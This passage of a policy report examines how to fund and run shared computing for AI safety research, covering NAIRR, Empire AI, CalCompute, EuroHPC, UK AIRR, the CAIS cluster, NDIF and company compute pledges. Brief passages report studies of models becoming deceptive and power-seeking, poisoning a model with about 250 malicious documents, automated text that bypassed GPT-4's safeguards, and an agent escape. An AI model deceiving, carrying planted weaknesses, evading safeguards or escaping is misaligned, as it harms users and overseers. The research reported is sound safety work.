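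NAIRR has two useful features for safety researchers. One of its four official goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust", so they can cite that goal when arguing for a share of its resources. NSF also requires a user forum that elects its own chair and board and is independent of the Operations Center. Neither feature reserves computing time for safety work.

### State consortia in New York and California

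Empire AI, a consortium in New York, pays for the hardware that the NAIRR award leaves out. According to the Central New York Business Journal, it is a nonprofit corporation with its own bylaws and a board that includes state and university representatives. Tom Secunda, a Bloomberg co-founder and one of the project's donors, chairs the board.

New York State first contributed a $250 million capital grant in 2024, according to *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024). Governor Hochul proposed another $90 million in 2025, alongside $50 million from new members, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025). Three institutions joined in that round, paying an average of about $17 million each. The consortium now has ten members and more than $500 million in public and private funding. Up to $340 million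 of that is state capital, almost ten times the NAIRR award.

There is less money for running the machines. Both funding rounds list $25 million over ten years from the State University of New York. Even if these are separate sums, they provide only $5 million a year for electricity, repairs and staff, and the members or the state must cover the rest. Legislators often prefer to pay once for a building and a machine, but these are of little use without money to run them.

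Empire AI builds in phases. A gift from the Simons Foundation paid for the first machine, Alpha, which opened in October 2024 and supported more than 130 projects. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models. When it came fully online in August 2026, over 300 projects were waiting to use it, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). The permanent facility, Gamma, is now due at the end of 2027, a year later than Empire AI expected in an earlier press release. Building in phases limits the damage from such a delay, since members can use Beta in the meantime.

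California has passed a law for a public computing cluster but has not funded it. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, provides for a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, called CalCompute. The statute, available on the legal database CounselStack, calls for a platform that is fully owned and hosted, preferably within the University of California. It requires a report on costs, governance and users by 1 January 2027. But under the last clause, the whole CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it.

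California left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review. An independent group then organised a consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The group includes researchers from seven California universities and is preparing the January report. Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding* appeals for donations to pay for writing such a report. Volunteers can produce a plan this way, but they cannot commit the state to build anything.

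In November 2026, the agency also proposed funding CalCompute through a surcharge that AI developers would pay on the fees they owe to independent verification organisations. Independent researchers could use the cluster to test advanced AI systems and their safety measures. The surcharge would free the facility from yearly budget negotiations, but its income would rise and fall with the amount of verification that developers buy. A 10 per cent surcharge on $50 million of fees would raise $5 million, less than NAIRR's coordination budget. The state would probably have to pay for the first machine.

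### Joint ownership in the European Union

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a public body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. A EuroHPC supercomputer is one that the undertaking owns outright or jointly with participating states (European Union, 2021). Each state appoints a member of the governing board, and a country must contribute money to join, according to draft statutes from the Council of the EU. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/1173* (2021) lists an end date of 31 December 2033 for the undertaking, so its founding law lets it run much longer than a grant would usually last.

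EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine computing power with support for researchers and companies. Its JUPITER machine in Germany is among the ten most powerful in the world (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). The most advanced AI Factories will have up to 25,000 AI processors, which the Council of the EU (2025) considers enough only for "middle-range AI models".

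That is a lot for most safety research. If researchers had the whole machine, the experiment described earlier, with ten training runs of 7,000 GPU-hours each, would take less than three hours on 25,000 chips as fast as an H100. But they share it with other scientists, companies and public bodies, so it is hard to get time on it.

The EU now wants up to seven much larger AI Gigafactories, under a different legal form. Private consortia will build and run the sites, while EuroHPC and participating states buy computing time as "an anchor customer", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The companies are therefore responsible for replacing old chips. Public users have only the rights in the contract, so a government that wants time for safety research must reserve it before signing.

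The plan calls for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That makes at least 600,000 chips in total. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, the seven sites together would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025.

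Most of the money for Europe's seven planned AI gigafactories is still uncertain. The headline figure is €30 billion, with about €10 billion from public funds and €20 billion from private investment (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and member states should match it, which would cover a fifth of the public share. Most of the remainder depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

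The timetable has slipped too. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for one of the two lots is now 4 February 2027, to give member states time to finish their budget procedures. The sites should open within 18 months of selection, so those in the delayed lot are unlikely to operate before the second half of 2028. Joint ownership protects a facility if one government changes its mind, but every new purchase has to wait until many governments have secured the funding.

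### Proposals for a multinational AI laboratory

Some researchers want countries to go further and build a joint laboratory for frontier AI. People often call this a "CERN for AI", although the European Commission has also used the phrase for its gigafactories, which private consortia would run. The plans differ in purpose, and a laboratory that develops frontier models needs far more money and secrecy than one that gives outside researchers the means to study them.

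*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a detailed plan of the first kind. It is aimed at "AI bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little computing power to compete alone with the United States or China. These countries would pool their computers, data and staff to train frontier models.

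Under the plan, the partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states, so that enough skilled people work in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and would receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. Members would oversee appointed leaders who could make decisions quickly. The founding members would still have to agree on the exact shares and on how to release the models.

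Abecassis and colleagues argue that training suits pooling because its cost does not depend on how many people later use the model. If ten countries each train a similar model, they pay for the same work ten times. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. These researchers are a possible source of talent, but the figure does not show how many would move.

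Cost is a serious obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They warn that these projections are unreliable, and the real costs may be higher. At the projected prices, a partnership that bought one each year would spend about $37 billion over the three years, before salaries and electricity. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 alone is more than that, although it also covers serving users.

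The *Blueprint* replies that bridge powers do not need to match American spending. It cites the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with less money, and suggests that a partnership could concentrate on new methods or more reliable models. This is a reasonable case for a strong laboratory slightly behind the leaders, but weaker support for the claim that the partnership could reach the frontier, since richer companies can adopt new methods too.

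The plan also counted on more than €20 billion in EU commitments, far above the roughly €1 billion that was firm by July 2026.

Delays are already a problem. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027 and the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026. A year later, the EU had not chosen any gigafactories, and Alice Recoque was due in 2027. Allen and Taufer cite a five-month doubling time for the training compute of notable models, which would mean about fivefold growth during each year of delay. CERN itself took 14 years to get from approving its Large Hadron Collider to switching it on, which was acceptable in particle physics because nobody else was about to build a better collider.

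The plan's openness makes **security** harder to maintain, because every additional site and government gives more people a chance to steal a model's weights. A rival that steals them gets the model without paying to train it. The *Blueprint* suggests different levels of participation to reflect national security risks, but a member that pays billions will probably expect full access. The partnership would also rely on American chips, so the US government could restrict a project meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

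A multinational facility for safety research and audits would avoid much of this. At VISION's price per chip, 5,000 GPUs would cost about $300 million, or $30 million each if ten countries split the cost equally. The facility would not train frontier models, so its own work would be less worth stealing, but any closed models that developers placed there would need strong protection. Countries could set it up as a joint undertaking like EuroHPC, without waiting for a treaty.

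### Clauses for a long-term agreement

Before the partners buy the hardware, they need to decide how they will pay to replace it. A $40 million machine replaced every four years costs $10 million a year, or $1 million for each of ten equal members. The agreement can require members to pay this into a separate fund. If a company contributes computing time instead of money, the contract should state the amount in GPU-hours on a named type of chip, with a right to newer chips after a set period. A pledge of "$5 million in cloud credits" is hard to plan around because the company sets the price of its own service.

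Staff need protection against funding gaps between awards. The host could employ the core engineers permanently while the members share the cost and keep a reserve of one year's salaries. For 35 people at $200,000 each, the reserve would be $7 million, equal to one year of the NAIRR award, so members would have to build it up gradually. If a university and the facility share a post, the contract should specify how the person divides their time and who pays if one side withdraws. NSF requires NAIRR's director to spend more than half their time on the job, which is a sensible minimum for anyone in charge.

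Researchers should have the right to publish without permission from whoever supplied the money or the computers. METR had no such right in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. A supplier could have 30 days to identify trade secrets or security flaws in a draft and ask the researchers to remove or delay those details, but it should have no veto over the findings. The agreement should also forbid the supplier to cut off a project's computing time because of the results.

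Review dates let a funder make a long commitment without being stuck with a bad facility. NAIRR's review at 24 months is early enough to correct mistakes. The funder should decide on renewal at least 18 months before the money ends, by month 42 of a five-year award, so that staff do not start leaving while they wait. The reviewers should be independent of the host and the suppliers.

The review also needs suitable measures. Those NSF suggests for NAIRR include the number of users, patents, startups and papers at leading AI conferences. A facility could do well on all of these without supporting any safety research. A facility built for safety research should also report how many GPU-hours went to safety projects, how long applicants waited, and how many claims by developers its users managed to check.

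Exit terms matter most to the members who stay. If one of ten equal members leaves, the others must each pay 11 per cent more to keep the same budget. If three leave, the increase is 43 per cent, which could drive more members out. Two years' notice, with full payment until the end, gives the rest time to find a new member or plan a smaller facility. The departing member should leave its share of the hardware behind, and its researchers should be able to finish the projects they have started. The agreement should also name who receives the machines and remaining money if the arrangement ends.

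## Running a shared computing facility for safety researchers

The operators of a shared computer have to decide what hardware to provide, who may use it and for how long. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a useful case because it publishes its access rules and has had an outside evaluation. But it serves every field of research, so a safety facility would need to change some of its rules. Two smaller facilities have narrower purposes. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, lends a cluster of chips to safety researchers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study the internals of large open models remotely.

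### The UK AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives scientists, public bodies and small companies free time on national supercomputers. Its £250 million first stage paid for two machines, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, and 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. In October 2026 Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, replaced Dawn in the programme.

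London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation for the government, which published the results in November 2026. Salmon reports that the consultancy called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects at 43 universities. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they spent getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These are users' own judgements, and a survey of users leaves out rejected applicants and researchers who never applied.

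The evidence on unmet need is mixed. The evaluation found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to approach the limit. One reason is Sovereign AI, a government venture fund that gives start-ups time on the machines. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* states that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both can be true, because each call offers a fixed number of hours and can be oversubscribed while the machine still has unused time. Oversubscription is also weak evidence by itself, because researchers request more time when it is free. A better measure is the number of hours requested in good proposals that the facility rejected for lack of capacity.

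Forecasts of national demand help a planner even less. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, puts current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting the lower current figure would take 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of the demand, but 15 per cent of 33 billion hours is about 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year running nonstop.

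The government has pledged to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, and its 2025 plan set aside more than £1 billion for this. If £250 million bought the starting capacity, the government has to buy 19 times as much for £1 billion, at about a fifth of the original price per unit. That is only plausible if it buys much of the hardware late in the decade, when chips are cheaper. Twentyfold growth over five years is 1.8-fold a year, whereas the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year until March 2025. If the companies kept up that pace, AIRR would be about seven times further behind them in 2030 than when the government made the pledge. Electricity may also slow the expansion. Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee is examining power costs and grid connections.

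### Buying or renting the chips

Isambard-AI cost about $300 million (Olson 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). That is $55,000 per chip, close to the $59,000 per chip that Texas A&M paid for its VISION machine. The cost per hour of use depends on how long the chips last and how much of the time researchers use them. The hourly costs in the table are $55,000 divided by the hours of use, and they exclude electricity and staff.

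| Share of time in use | Three years | Five years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $5.24 | $3.14 | $2.25 |
| 70% | $2.99 | $1.80 | $1.28 |
| 90% | $2.33 | $1.40 | $1.00 |

The usual argument against buying is that the machine soon becomes obsolete. Isambard-AI has aged slowly by one measure, falling only from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026. Bede, a cluster shared by eight universities in northern England, gives a better idea of what happens later. It has some recent Grace-Hopper chips and many V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports that the newer chips are oversubscribed while the V100s have spare capacity, although they still work well for some jobs. Demand for old chips falls before they stop working, so an owner should expect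 the machine to be busy less of the time as it ages. If it is busy 90 per cent of the time for three years and 40 per cent for the next two, it averages 70 per cent over the five years.

Renting a cluster does not guarantee newer hardware, but it makes changing the cluster's size easier. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rents its cluster from Oracle. *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 80 A100s, a chip from 2020 that is a generation older than those in Isambard-AI. CAIS once had 256 A100s, according to an older page on its website, and an owner could not have shed two-thirds of its chips so easily.

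Suppose a facility needs 80 chips like Isambard-AI's and a cloud company charges $3 an hour for each. Reserving them all year costs $2.1 million, whether or not anyone uses them, or $10.5 million over five years. Buying them costs $4.4 million, plus $1.8 million over five years if electricity and repairs come to 50 cents per chip-hour. Owning is then much cheaper, at $6.2 million in total. But if rental prices fall by 30 per cent a year and the facility can renegotiate annually, five years of renting costs $5.8 million, slightly less than owning. The facility needs engineers either way, so their pay makes little difference to the choice.

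A facility with less than three years of secure funding should therefore rent. One with five years of funding and steady demand should probably buy enough chips for its normal load and rent more for busy periods. AIRR may be moving towards a mix of owned and rented chips, as the UK government added a "cloud access call" to the programme in July 2026, according to the change log for its *AI Research Resource* (2026).

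Ownership also helps when a grant ends. Bede's funding ran out in July 2026, and six of the eight universities paid to keep it running for another year. A rented cluster would have gone back to the cloud company. Researchers from outside the group lost their allocation, however, so a facility that promises outsiders time should specify in the agreement who will pay for it after the first grant.

### Choosing the chips

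Researchers have to adapt their software to the chips, which may take longer than a short allocation allows. Most AI code is written for Nvidia's GPUs first. Dawn's chips came from Intel and Zenith's come from AMD, so a group that had adapted its code to Dawn may have to adapt it again. Isambard-AI's main processor is an Arm design, so programs compiled for ordinary servers also have to be rebuilt to run on it. A safety facility with few engineers should buy the chips its users already know unless another type is much cheaper.

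Memory often matters more than speed for work on model internals. Each server in the CAIS cluster has eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each, enough to hold a model of about 300 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. Larger models must be split across servers, which requires fast connections between them. People who are still writing and testing code need much less. In its plan for *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, the UK research computing project SHAREing suggests dividing some GPUs into smaller parts for interactive use.

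### Deciding who gets time

AIRR accepts only projects that take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the government's main research funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), sets out the rules for Gateway, AIRR's entry route. A project leader must be under contract to an eligible organisation for longer than the project lasts, which excludes people who work alone. Companies may apply but must pay part of a project's cost.

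A staff member gives each Gateway application a light review and places it in one of three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before, and the middle tier gets whatever is left. If there isn't enough for everyone in a tier, UKRI chooses partly at random. It allocates time every two weeks and aims to give successful applicants access within a month of applying.

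A partial lottery is a sensible way to award small allocations. Reviewers can usually recognise a weak proposal, but they have little basis for ranking twenty good ones, and a full expert review could cost more than the computing time. Large awards deserve more scrutiny. A good test for them is the one the government used in 2025, when it asked applicants for ambitious projects on Isambard-AI to show that a shortage of compute, "not expertise", was limiting their progress.

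AIRR's criteria put safety researchers at a disadvantage. Reviewers ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other priorities. Neither the six missions nor the eight industrial sectors include AI safety, although UKRI lists robustness and explanation among its suggested topics. An applicant studying deception in language models has to argue that the work supports some other priority.

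The *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, by contrast, require staff to approve each project in advance and limit projects to the safety of machine learning. Work that makes AI more capable in general is out of scope, even if it also makes AI safer, and anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved purpose can lose access. In practice, safety work is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. For example, better methods for finding errors in a model's reasoning could improve both its safety and its abilities. A facility with such a rule should publish examples of projects it accepted and rejected, so that applicants can predict whether theirs will be approved.

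CAIS also at one point accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This saves the staff a round of review, but a researcher whom the funder overlooks gets neither the grant nor access to the computing power.

### Safety's share and the AI Security Institute

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. These figures don't show how much of the machine's time went to safety research. Two of the ten projects in the university's collection of user stories concern AI safety, but a university chooses such stories for their variety and appeal. AIRR could measure the share by asking every applicant to state their project's field and publishing the hours used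 in each field.

Both safety projects involved the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests frontier models. The government promised the institute priority access to AIRR when it founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Unlike a fixed share, the value of priority access depends on how many hours the institute may claim and how quickly.

Safety researchers sometimes need a machine this large because their experiments, like these two, must control a model's training data from the start and so can't use a finished model. Geodesic Research, working with the institute, trained language models from scratch on text that included invented stories and articles about AI. Models trained on examples of badly behaved AI became more deceptive and power-seeking, while positive examples had the opposite effect even at just 0.1 per cent of the training data. In the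 other project, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model, and that the model's size hardly mattered.

### How much time to give each project

AIRR's routes offer allocations of different sizes and lengths. The last column of the next table shows how many GPUs each allocation would keep running continuously.

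| Route | Open to | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | Researchers and companies | Up to 10,000 | Three months | 5 |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Three months | 9 |
| AIRR Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams | 50,000–150,000 | Six months | 11–34 |
| CAIS cluster | Approved safety projects | No limit | About four or eight months, renewable | Depends on the queue |

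A Gateway award gives a researcher about four GPUs for three months, which is as many as a typical academic already has. It is useful for people who have no GPUs and for testing code before a larger application. UKRI allows one 50 per cent top-up for projects that have used over 90 per cent of their time, which rewards teams that start promptly.

CAIS sets no limit on GPU-hours and relies on its scheduling software, Slurm, which gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. No job may run for more than 48 hours without special permission, so researchers have to save their progress on longer jobs and restart them. Access expires at one of three review dates a year, set just after major conference deadlines, unless project leaders report on their work. The system is simple and wastes little time, but users cannot be sure of finishing by a given date. CAIS warns that reserving GPUs may be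 impossible in the weeks before a conference deadline.

A cluster of 80 GPUs that is busy 70 per cent of the time supplies about 490,000 GPU-hours a year, or 9,800 for each of 50 projects. An A100 does about a third as many operations per second as an H100 or the GPU in a GH200, so 9,800 hours on the CAIS cluster's A100s provide as much computation as about 3,100 hours on Isambard-AI's GH200s. The table shows what one project could do with 9,800 hours on A100s, assuming that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text and that the GPUs reach 40 per cent of their peak speed.

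| Use of 9,800 A100-hours | Amount |
|---|---|
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens | About 37 models |
| Train an existing 8-billion-parameter model further on 100 million tokens | About 900 runs |
| Keep a 70-billion-parameter model loaded on two chips | About 200 days |
| Keep a 1-trillion-parameter model loaded on four servers | About 13 days |

This is plenty for many experiments on small models, but it would not have been enough for the study of malicious documents. The largest models in that study had 13 billion parameters. Training one of them on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 45,000 A100-hours, or more than four and a half shares, and the researchers needed more than one such model.

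Projects' computing needs vary so widely that equal shares suit few of them well. On Isambard-AI, one air-pollution project needed only two days on eight GPUs (384 GPU-hours), while a team building language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages has used more than half a million GPU-hours. A safety facility with 490,000 GPU-hours could give 65,000 each to three large projects, 10,000 each to 20 medium ones and 500 each to 100 small ones, leaving 45,000 for overruns and for repeating important results.

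### Sharing one copy of a large model

NDIF avoids much of this rationing for research on model internals. Northeastern University leads the project, with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. Its operators load a large open-weight model onto their own servers. On an ordinary computer, a researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to record or change, and sends it to NDIF. The servers run it alongside other users' requests and return the results.

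A shared facility needs fewer GPUs because many researchers can use the same copy of a model in memory. If 50 researchers each loaded their own copy of a trillion-parameter model, they would need 1,250 H100s, whereas sharing one copy takes 25 and perhaps some more to keep the queue short. Researchers also avoid the work of setting up a model that spans several servers.

NDIF's operators decide which models to offer, and a study that trains models from scratch still needs its own GPUs, so NDIF works best alongside a cluster. A safety facility could keep two or three widely used models loaded for everyone and leave the remaining chips for training.

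### Engineering support and security

Small clusters are expensive to staff per GPU-hour. Two engineers at $200,000 each add about 80 cents to the cost of every GPU-hour on a busy 80-GPU cluster. On a machine the size of Isambard-AI, a team of 35 at the same pay would add about 20 cents. A safety programme could save money by placing its GPUs in a larger centre and paying for one or two engineers who know safety research.

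These engineers can help most where AI researchers' working habits differ from how supercomputers usually operate. Many AI researchers write code in interactive notebooks and see results at once, while a supercomputer puts jobs in a queue. SHAREing plans to ask AI researchers what puts them off large shared machines. The remedies it is considering include notebooks on the supercomputer and easier ways to run software packaged elsewhere.

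**Security** matters because some safety experiments are dangerous by design. Researchers may store test questions about weapons or train a model to deceive people. Each project needs storage that other users cannot read, and the facility should agree with each team in advance which models and data the team may release. Tests of agents also need limits on internet access, especially at a university, which would have fewer staff than OpenAI to notice an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face.

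A shared machine can handle sensitive material. Medical researchers have used Isambard-AI to train models on NHS patient data, which stayed in the UK throughout. But ordinary access checks can be light. For example, UKRI requires applicants to use official email addresses, which helps confirm where they work but provides little evidence of what they intend to do.

### Measuring success

An evaluation can credit a facility only with research that would not have happened without it. London Economics' survey cannot separate AIRR's effect from the quality of the teams AIRR selected, since good teams might have found computing time elsewhere. The companion report on the UK's public investment in AI compute has the same problem, because its central estimate of a £6 return for every £1 spent depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done.

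UKRI's partial lottery could avoid this problem. Applicants in the same tier who win or lose the draw should be similar on average, apart from chance differences and any priority for new users. UKRI could follow both groups for two years and compare what they publish and build. If the losers did almost as well, the computing time would be better spent on other kinds of project. A safety facility that uses a lottery could run the same comparison from its first year by sending a short questionnaire to the applicants it turned down.

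High use alone is a poor measure of a facility's success. A facility can keep its machine full by accepting long, wasteful jobs, and one that keeps some chips free for urgent work will look less efficient by this measure.

### Closed models and a reserve for auditors

Shared machines rarely help researchers look inside closed models, because the companies will not put the weights there. Isambard-AI has more than 4,000 users, and developers see each account as another possible way to steal the weights. Governments may also object. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, as Olson notes, so a British university could hardly count on permission to host the weights of such a model.

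Work on open models can reveal weaknesses in closed ones. A team that used the CAIS cluster found a way to automatically generate text that bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. They developed the attack on open models, whose internals they could use to guide the search for such text, and then found that it also worked on closed models.

The normal application process is too slow for an auditor who wants to build tests or run a judge model on a shared machine. Gateway takes about a month from application to access, and some outside evaluators have had only a week for the whole job.

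A facility could solve this by reserving time for approved auditors. On an 80-chip cluster, two of the ten servers would supply about 10,800 GPU-hours in four weeks. That is nearly three times what Goyal and colleagues used to train the detectors behind their main results. Other researchers could use the two servers between audits if they agreed to let the facility stop their jobs at a few hours' notice. The facility would then lose little computing time to the reserve.

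The facility would have to approve auditors before they need computing time, so that an audit can start within a day or two. Its rules should permit tests of dangerous abilities, which a ban on capabilities research might otherwise seem to forbid. It should hide auditors' files and job records from other users and from any company that supplies the facility, because even a job's name could reveal which unreleased model someone is testing.

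To host a closed model's weights, the facility would also need separate servers with no connection to the shared network, in a locked room that only a few people could enter. The developer would probably want its own engineers there to install the model and the software that runs it. For a single audit, running the auditor's programs on the developer's servers, as Casper and colleagues propose, would usually be cheaper and safer.

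## Securing compute from AI companies and chip makers

A facility that cannot buy enough chips can ask the companies that make or own them for compute. Companies usually give credits for a single project or pledge compute over several years. A government could also require AI developers to set aside a share of their compute for safety research.

Credits are prepaid use of a company's service. They cannot be used to pay salaries, and they tie the work to the company's software. A pledge of several years gives a facility time to hire staff and plan large experiments, but may leave it with more users than it can support once the pledge ends. If a rule required each developer to set aside a share of its compute for safety research, the amount would grow with the developer's total compute and would not depend on its goodwill. However, the developer's own staff would use that compute unless the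 rule reserved some of it for outsiders.

### Credits for single projects

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. The company released its own open-weight model, Inkling, this year. The credits are for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, but $50,000 spent on rented chips at $2.50 an hour would buy 20,000 GPU-hours, twice the largest first award from the UK's AIRR Gateway.

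Thinking Machines suggests topics but accepts others. One suggested experiment would train a model in defensive cyber skills and measure how much the training also helps attackers. Another would estimate how much time, data and computing power an attacker needs to remove a model's safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in both because it releases open-weight models, but the second experiment could produce evidence against releasing a model.

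The limit to open-weight models excludes work on closed ones, but it makes researchers less dependent on the company. Other researchers can repeat the experiments on their own machines. Experiments run with credits for a closed model are harder to repeat because the developer can change or withdraw the model.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, also offers computing time through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, along with workspace in San Francisco or Berlin and grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000. Unlike AIRR, it accepts applications from individuals. Staff review all proposals and send the strong ones to technical advisers, a process that takes about three months. Foresight strongly favours projects that use AI as their main tool and people who will work in one of its two hubs, so a researcher with a good theory project in another city would probably do better applying elsewhere.

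The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI under control. When the project launched in July 2025, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits for the funded researchers, but the institute runs the competition that selects them. The full £5 million would buy about 2.7 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, as much as an 80-chip cluster supplies in five and a half years at 70 per cent use.

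### Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers

On 13 October 2026 Nvidia announced "a compute donation valued at $250 million over five years" for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to its press release at Targeted News Service. The company will provide $50 million worth of computing a year through its cloud partners, on machines in Britain. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that nobody has signed a contract yet. Nvidia still has to choose the providers and agree the technical design and commercial terms.

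Most of the compute should go to the wider UK safety research community. The rest is for Imperial College London and two new university laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not disclose how much each will get. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) reports that Imperial has not said which projects or departments will benefit.

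The most important term still missing from reports of the announcement is who will choose among applicants from the wider community. Until a contract gives that job to an independent body, applicants should assume that Nvidia or its cloud partners will influence the selection.

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys 20 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips constantly for a year. At $5, it buys half as much. The lower price is plausible for chips like those in Isambard-AI, which cost about $1.80 per hour of use over five years, excluding electricity and staff. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work in that time.

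With 2,300 chips, safety researchers would have the equivalent of about 42 per cent of Isambard-AI to themselves. The facility could make 300 awards of 65,000 GPU-hours a year, each enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch. This is a very large gift by the standards of academic safety research, though its value is only a thousandth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

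The price Nvidia puts on each GPU-hour could make its gift look larger than it is. If the contract counts each hour at $5 and researchers could rent the same chip for $2.50, the $250 million pledge is worth $125 million to them. If the market price starts at $2.50 and falls by 30 per cent a year, the pledge buys about 231 million GPU-hours over the five years under a contract that follows the market, but 100 million under one that keeps the opening price. The contract should therefore count GPU-hours instead of dollars, and provide more of them whenever the market price falls.

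Nvidia is providing computing capacity rather than grant payments, according to EconoTimes in *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), so someone else will have to pay the staff. BOLD and SOFAIR together have up to £60 million of public money over six years, or about $13 million a year. If they received a quarter of Nvidia's compute, it would be worth nearly as much per year, at its stated value, as their public funding. They could then lose about half their resources when the pledge ends in 2031.

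The pledge also ties the research to Nvidia's products, since the work will run on Nvidia chips and use OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia technologies for making agents secure. Dina points out that the company is paying for access to computing that its own partners sell. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $250 Million UK Compute Pledge Is Also a Market-Building Move* (2026) argues that this creates demand for Nvidia's hardware and gives the company a foothold among researchers who may advise regulators. Koopman's *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (2026) reports a worry that Britain will rely even more on American technology. Isambard-AI already uses Nvidia chips, so the pledge adds to an existing dependence. A facility could limit this dependence by writing its experiments' code so that it can also run on other hardware, such as the AMD chips in Cambridge's Zenith.

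### Credits for a single institution

The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend more heavily on companies. Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the government will give the lab £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits, model access and technical support. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, but if the companies contribute the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of its resources by stated value, which it would lose if they withdrew.

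Credits for a company's models also differ from GPU time because they let a researcher use a model but not inspect its internals, unless the company grants deeper access. That is enough for a biologist searching for signs of an outbreak, but not for a safety researcher who needs the model's activations.

| Offer | What researchers get | Size | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Credits for training open-weight models | Up to $50,000 per project | The company's training service |
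| Foresight Institute | Cash, computing time and workspace | Typically $30,000–$100,000 per project | The nonprofit's research priorities |
| Alignment Project | Grants and cloud credits | Up to £5 million in credits at launch | Amazon's cloud |
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Time on rented chips | $50 million a year for five years | Nvidia's chips, partners and unsettled terms |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Credits, model access and technical support | Up to £200 million | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |

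### Requiring a share of a developer's compute

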